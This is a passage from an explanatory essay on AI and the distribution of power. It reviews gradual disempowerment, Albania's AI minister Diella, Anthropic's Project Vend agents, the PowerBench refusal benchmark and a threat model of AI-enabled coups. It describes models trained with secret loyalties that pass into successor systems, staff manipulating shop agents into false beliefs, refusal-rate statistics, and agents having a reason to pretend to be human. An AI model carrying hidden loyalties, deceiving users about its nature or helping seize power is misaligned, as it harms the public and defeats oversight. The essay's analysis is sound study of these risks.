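*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, tested whether flawed AI advice affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The study gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with suggestions from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who got sound suggestions scored 84.9%. The bad advice changed some conclusions even though all the doctors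 had taken a course on using AI. The trial was small, and the doctors might have been more careful with real patients.

### Losing influence without an opponent

Priya could go back to reading every application herself, but a society would find it harder to take back the work it had given to AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes even if no AI system ever tried to take power.

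Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states mostly give people some of what they want, and offer two explanations. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also need people to work, which creates an incentive to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think the second explanation matters more and is easy to overlook, because every economy and state so far has needed people.

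People are both the workers and the customers in the economy. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have earned the money to buy it. If AI systems did most of the work, the money would no longer go mainly to workers. Companies would still have strong reasons to hand the work to AI. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals, and it would have to cover the costs of minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, which apply to human workers but not to machines.

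People might get richer and still lose influence. Suppose an economy grows twentyfold while people's share of its income falls from 100% to 10%. They can buy twice as much, but 90% of all spending now serves other purposes, such as building more computers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If people and computing companies then needed the same land and energy, people might be outbid for things they can't live without, which would be absolute disempowerment.

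In the argument about culture, ideas and customs spread from person to person and compete for attention. Many harmful ideas have spread this way, but an idea that ruined everyone who believed it would eventually run out of believers. AI systems could remove this limit because they can also create ideas, pass them on and learn from one another's output. An early example came in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to call itself Sydney and became moody and sometimes hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney, which did little harm, spread partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

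States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to be more responsive. Even autocrats have had to educate their workers, and in South Korea and Taiwan that education helped bring about democracy two generations later. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies, and used machines for administration and defence, would have less reason to listen to anyone but those companies.

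Citizens in such a state would be in much the same position as Dan under his dictator. Today they resemble the investors in the dispute between Dowding and Lukes. A single worker who stays at home changes nothing, but a government has to care what workers as a group want because together they could bring the country to a halt. Citizens would lose this collective power if machines could replace them, even if every constitution stayed the same. They could still vote, but keeping governments responsive would depend more on elections.

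Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to make losses in the others harder to resist. For example, voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that had profited from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on lobbying and changing public opinion.

### Would people let it happen?

One objection is that gradual disempowerment might stop itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of it for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost their influence. Mass unemployment could cut companies' sales, bring down governments or cause riots at data centres, and any of these might slow the progress that was supposed to cause further losses. This is a serious gap in those accounts, but a disruption would help people only if they still had enough influence to use it. A country that slowed down might also fall behind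 one that didn't.

It is also unclear who would lose. AI systems have owners, so money that no longer went to workers would at first go to shareholders or, through taxes, to governments. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on dividends or a basic income, and add that some AI systems might one day effectively own themselves. Until then, though, a small group of owners might gain much of the influence that everyone else lost. That would be bad for most people, but it differs from the disempowerment of humanity.

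Another objection is that if everyone had a capable and loyal AI adviser, the advisers could warn people about where things were heading and help them agree on a response. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. Each company may be better off replacing its workers even if all companies would prefer a world where none did, much as each polluted town in Dowding's example feared acting alone. Good advisers might make agreements easier to reach and enforce, but companies that wanted to block an agreement could use such advisers just as easily.

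Oil states offer some evidence about governments that depend little on their citizens' labour. Several Gulf monarchies fund themselves from oil and allow their citizens little say. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions long before it found oil. This suggests that institutions can survive some loss of the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped to create them. It doesn't show whether they would survive if a state needed hardly any of its people, since even the Gulf monarchies rely on human workers, soldiers and police.

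The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all kinds of work. People will keep much of their bargaining power if there are still large areas of work where they outperform AI or where customers insist on a person.

### A minister and a chief executive

Albania gave an AI system an office before it had any clear control over decisions. The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people find documents on the government's website. In September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a minister who would oversee all public procurement and make it "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella.

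Diella's formal authority was doubtful from the start. According to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, so observers regard the appointment as symbolic. Diella's speech to parliament responded that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

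There is even less evidence that Diella has real authority. The Albanian Government counts 972,000 interactions with Diella by September 2025 and 36,000 documents carrying its digital seal, but these come from its work as an assistant. In February 2026 the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August it still had no working role in tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Diella would "eventually" help to evaluate them and that the government had yet to explain fully how.

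Diella still has the title of minister. On 17 November 2026, the public broadcaster's headline described "Minister Diella" presenting a new system of centralised procurement (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). But in the government's own account, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (Media and Information Agency), Rama promises that technology will support every step of the process while people continue to make the decisions.

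If Diella begins to judge tenders, the people who build and instruct it may have more control over the results than it does. A bidder who can't bribe the software could still bribe someone who can change its instructions or data. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging other tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The investigation continues, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect contracts.

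Rama's government also planned to give each of 83 members of parliament an AI assistant by the end of 2026. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, says the assistants would brief members on sessions they had missed and suggest how to respond in debates. The assistants would hold no office, but they could easily affect more votes than the minister does, because a member who missed a debate might know only what the assistant's briefing included.

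An AI chief executive at Anthropic had more duties than Diella but little more control. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes small office shops run by Claudius, an AI agent that had lost money by giving customers too many discounts. So Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave it an AI boss, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

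Seymour, the chief executive, approved about 89% of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and turned down more than a hundred. Discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the business even more per sale. The shops started to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Seymour. It gives more credit to better tools and to a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers.

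The customers, mostly Anthropic staff, had a good deal of influence over both agents. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and Seymour was ready to sign until another employee pointed out that American law had banned such contracts since 1958. When Claudius held a vote on what to call the new boss, staff persuaded it that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment had to step in and give the job back to Seymour, which they could do because the position depended on their recognition.

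### Helping people to gain power

An AI system can also affect who has power by helping some people more than others. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tests which requests models refuse when users seek to gain power or reduce someone else's. It defines power as a person's capacity to obtain the outcomes they want and distinguishes three types of request. An employee might ask how to build up her own reputation (self-empowerment), how to get a manager stripped of his responsibilities (disempowerment), or how to take over those responsibilities herself (power grabbing).

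They wrote 576 such requests, set in contexts such as workplaces, markets and governments, and affecting an individual, a group or a whole society. None of the requests named a method, so a model couldn't refuse on the grounds that the method was harmful. Another 192 requests would not shift power but touched on other things that models tend to refuse, such as dark fiction. Twelve American and twelve Chinese models were given all the requests, and another AI model judged whether each answer gave any real help.

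| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | 23.6% |
| No power shifted | 20.3% |

Of the three types of request that shift power, all 24 models refused power grabbing most often and self-empowerment least often. The refusal rate for power grabbing was 6 percentage points higher than the other two rates combined. Martorell and colleagues suggest that models may object to giving power to someone who is willing to take it from others. Models also refused more often when more people stood to lose, declining 13.8% of power grabs against an individual and 41.3% of those against a society.

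When the researchers then had the user claim to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three types, but rose by only about 40% for requests that shifted no power. On requests that shifted power, this claim made a larger difference with more capable models. This caution may be welcome, but it also gives AI agents a reason to pretend to be human.

Nationality made a smaller difference. Both American and Chinese models were somewhat more likely to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. When American users could gain power without anyone losing it, models slightly favoured them. Refusal rates for users on the American and Chinese sides of the two countries' rivalry differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Small differences could still add up over millions of conversations, but PowerBench measures refusals, not whether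 anyone's power changed.

Many of the requests that models accepted were harmless. Someone who wants her boss's job is grabbing power by this definition, but most people would see nothing wrong with advising her. It is more worrying that models helped with more than half of the attempts to take power from a society. A person who is refused can also rephrase the request or try another model, and the average refusal rate ranged from about 1% for the most permissive model to 35% for the strictest. The tests allowed each user a single message and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which in a preliminary check made them refuse less.

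*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes the worst case. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might need hardly anyone's consent to seize power if AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers.

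Davidson and his co-authors see three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace their staff with AI systems that obey them personally, even when their orders are illegal. Someone with access to the training process could give a model a secret loyalty, which might persist as the government and the army adopted the model and as it helped build its successors. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning, and use them before others caught up.

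This danger doesn't require an AI system that wants power for itself, and a perfectly obedient one could make it greater. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several institutions that can watch one another. A model that refused would do some of what the Soviet unit did when it declined to attack. PowerBench suggests that models already have a weak tendency to refuse. But the people Davidson and his co-authors worry about, unlike ordinary users, might be able to retrain a model that refuses them, so sharing access and checking the training process would do more to stop them than refusals alone.

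The scenario still requires AI systems that can replace soldiers and police, and institutions that let one person control those systems. A government that automated its offices but kept a human army would still have to get its soldiers to obey.

### Can people keep a capable system from becoming powerful?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a system's capability is distinct from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A system may be capable of running a power station, but it can't do so unless someone connects it to the controls. They expect capabilities to keep growing and want people to focus on limiting the power systems get.

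Engineers can limit what an AI system is able to do in many ways. They can let a payroll agent read timesheets but not change bank details, following the principle of least privilege. They can keep logs and audit them, or install circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, because companies that don't will probably suffer. Diella's first year fits their view, since Albania made it a minister quickly but has taken much longer to give it any part in a tender.

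These limits work best on what a system does directly. Priya's ranking system has no permission to hire anyone, and taking away its access to payroll wouldn't change who gets an interview. A capable adviser can gain influence simply because its advice is good.

Suppose Priya has to answer a series of yes-or-no questions. She is right 80% of the time and her AI adviser is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

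adviser right, Priya wrong = 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19

Priya right, adviser wrong = 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

Priya and the adviser disagree on 23% of questions, and the adviser is right in about 83% of those cases (0.19 ÷ 0.23). Unless Priya can tell when the adviser is wrong, she will get the best results by always following the advice. Her own opinion then never changes the outcome, although she keeps the right to decide.

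Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because they doubt that AI advisers will get so far ahead on the questions where influence matters most. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, people will often have good reason to overrule an adviser on such questions. But the person who has to decide still has reason to defer to an adviser whose judgment is better than their own, even if it isn't superhuman.

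Priya may not mind deferring to an adviser that serves her goals, because she gets what she wants more often than she would by relying on her own judgement. She has more to worry about if the adviser favours someone else's interests, or if it becomes less reliable and she has stopped checking. She could protect herself by sometimes reaching her own answer before seeing the advice, or by reading a few of the applications the system rejected. A second AI adviser would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. Seymour Cash, for example, ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots.
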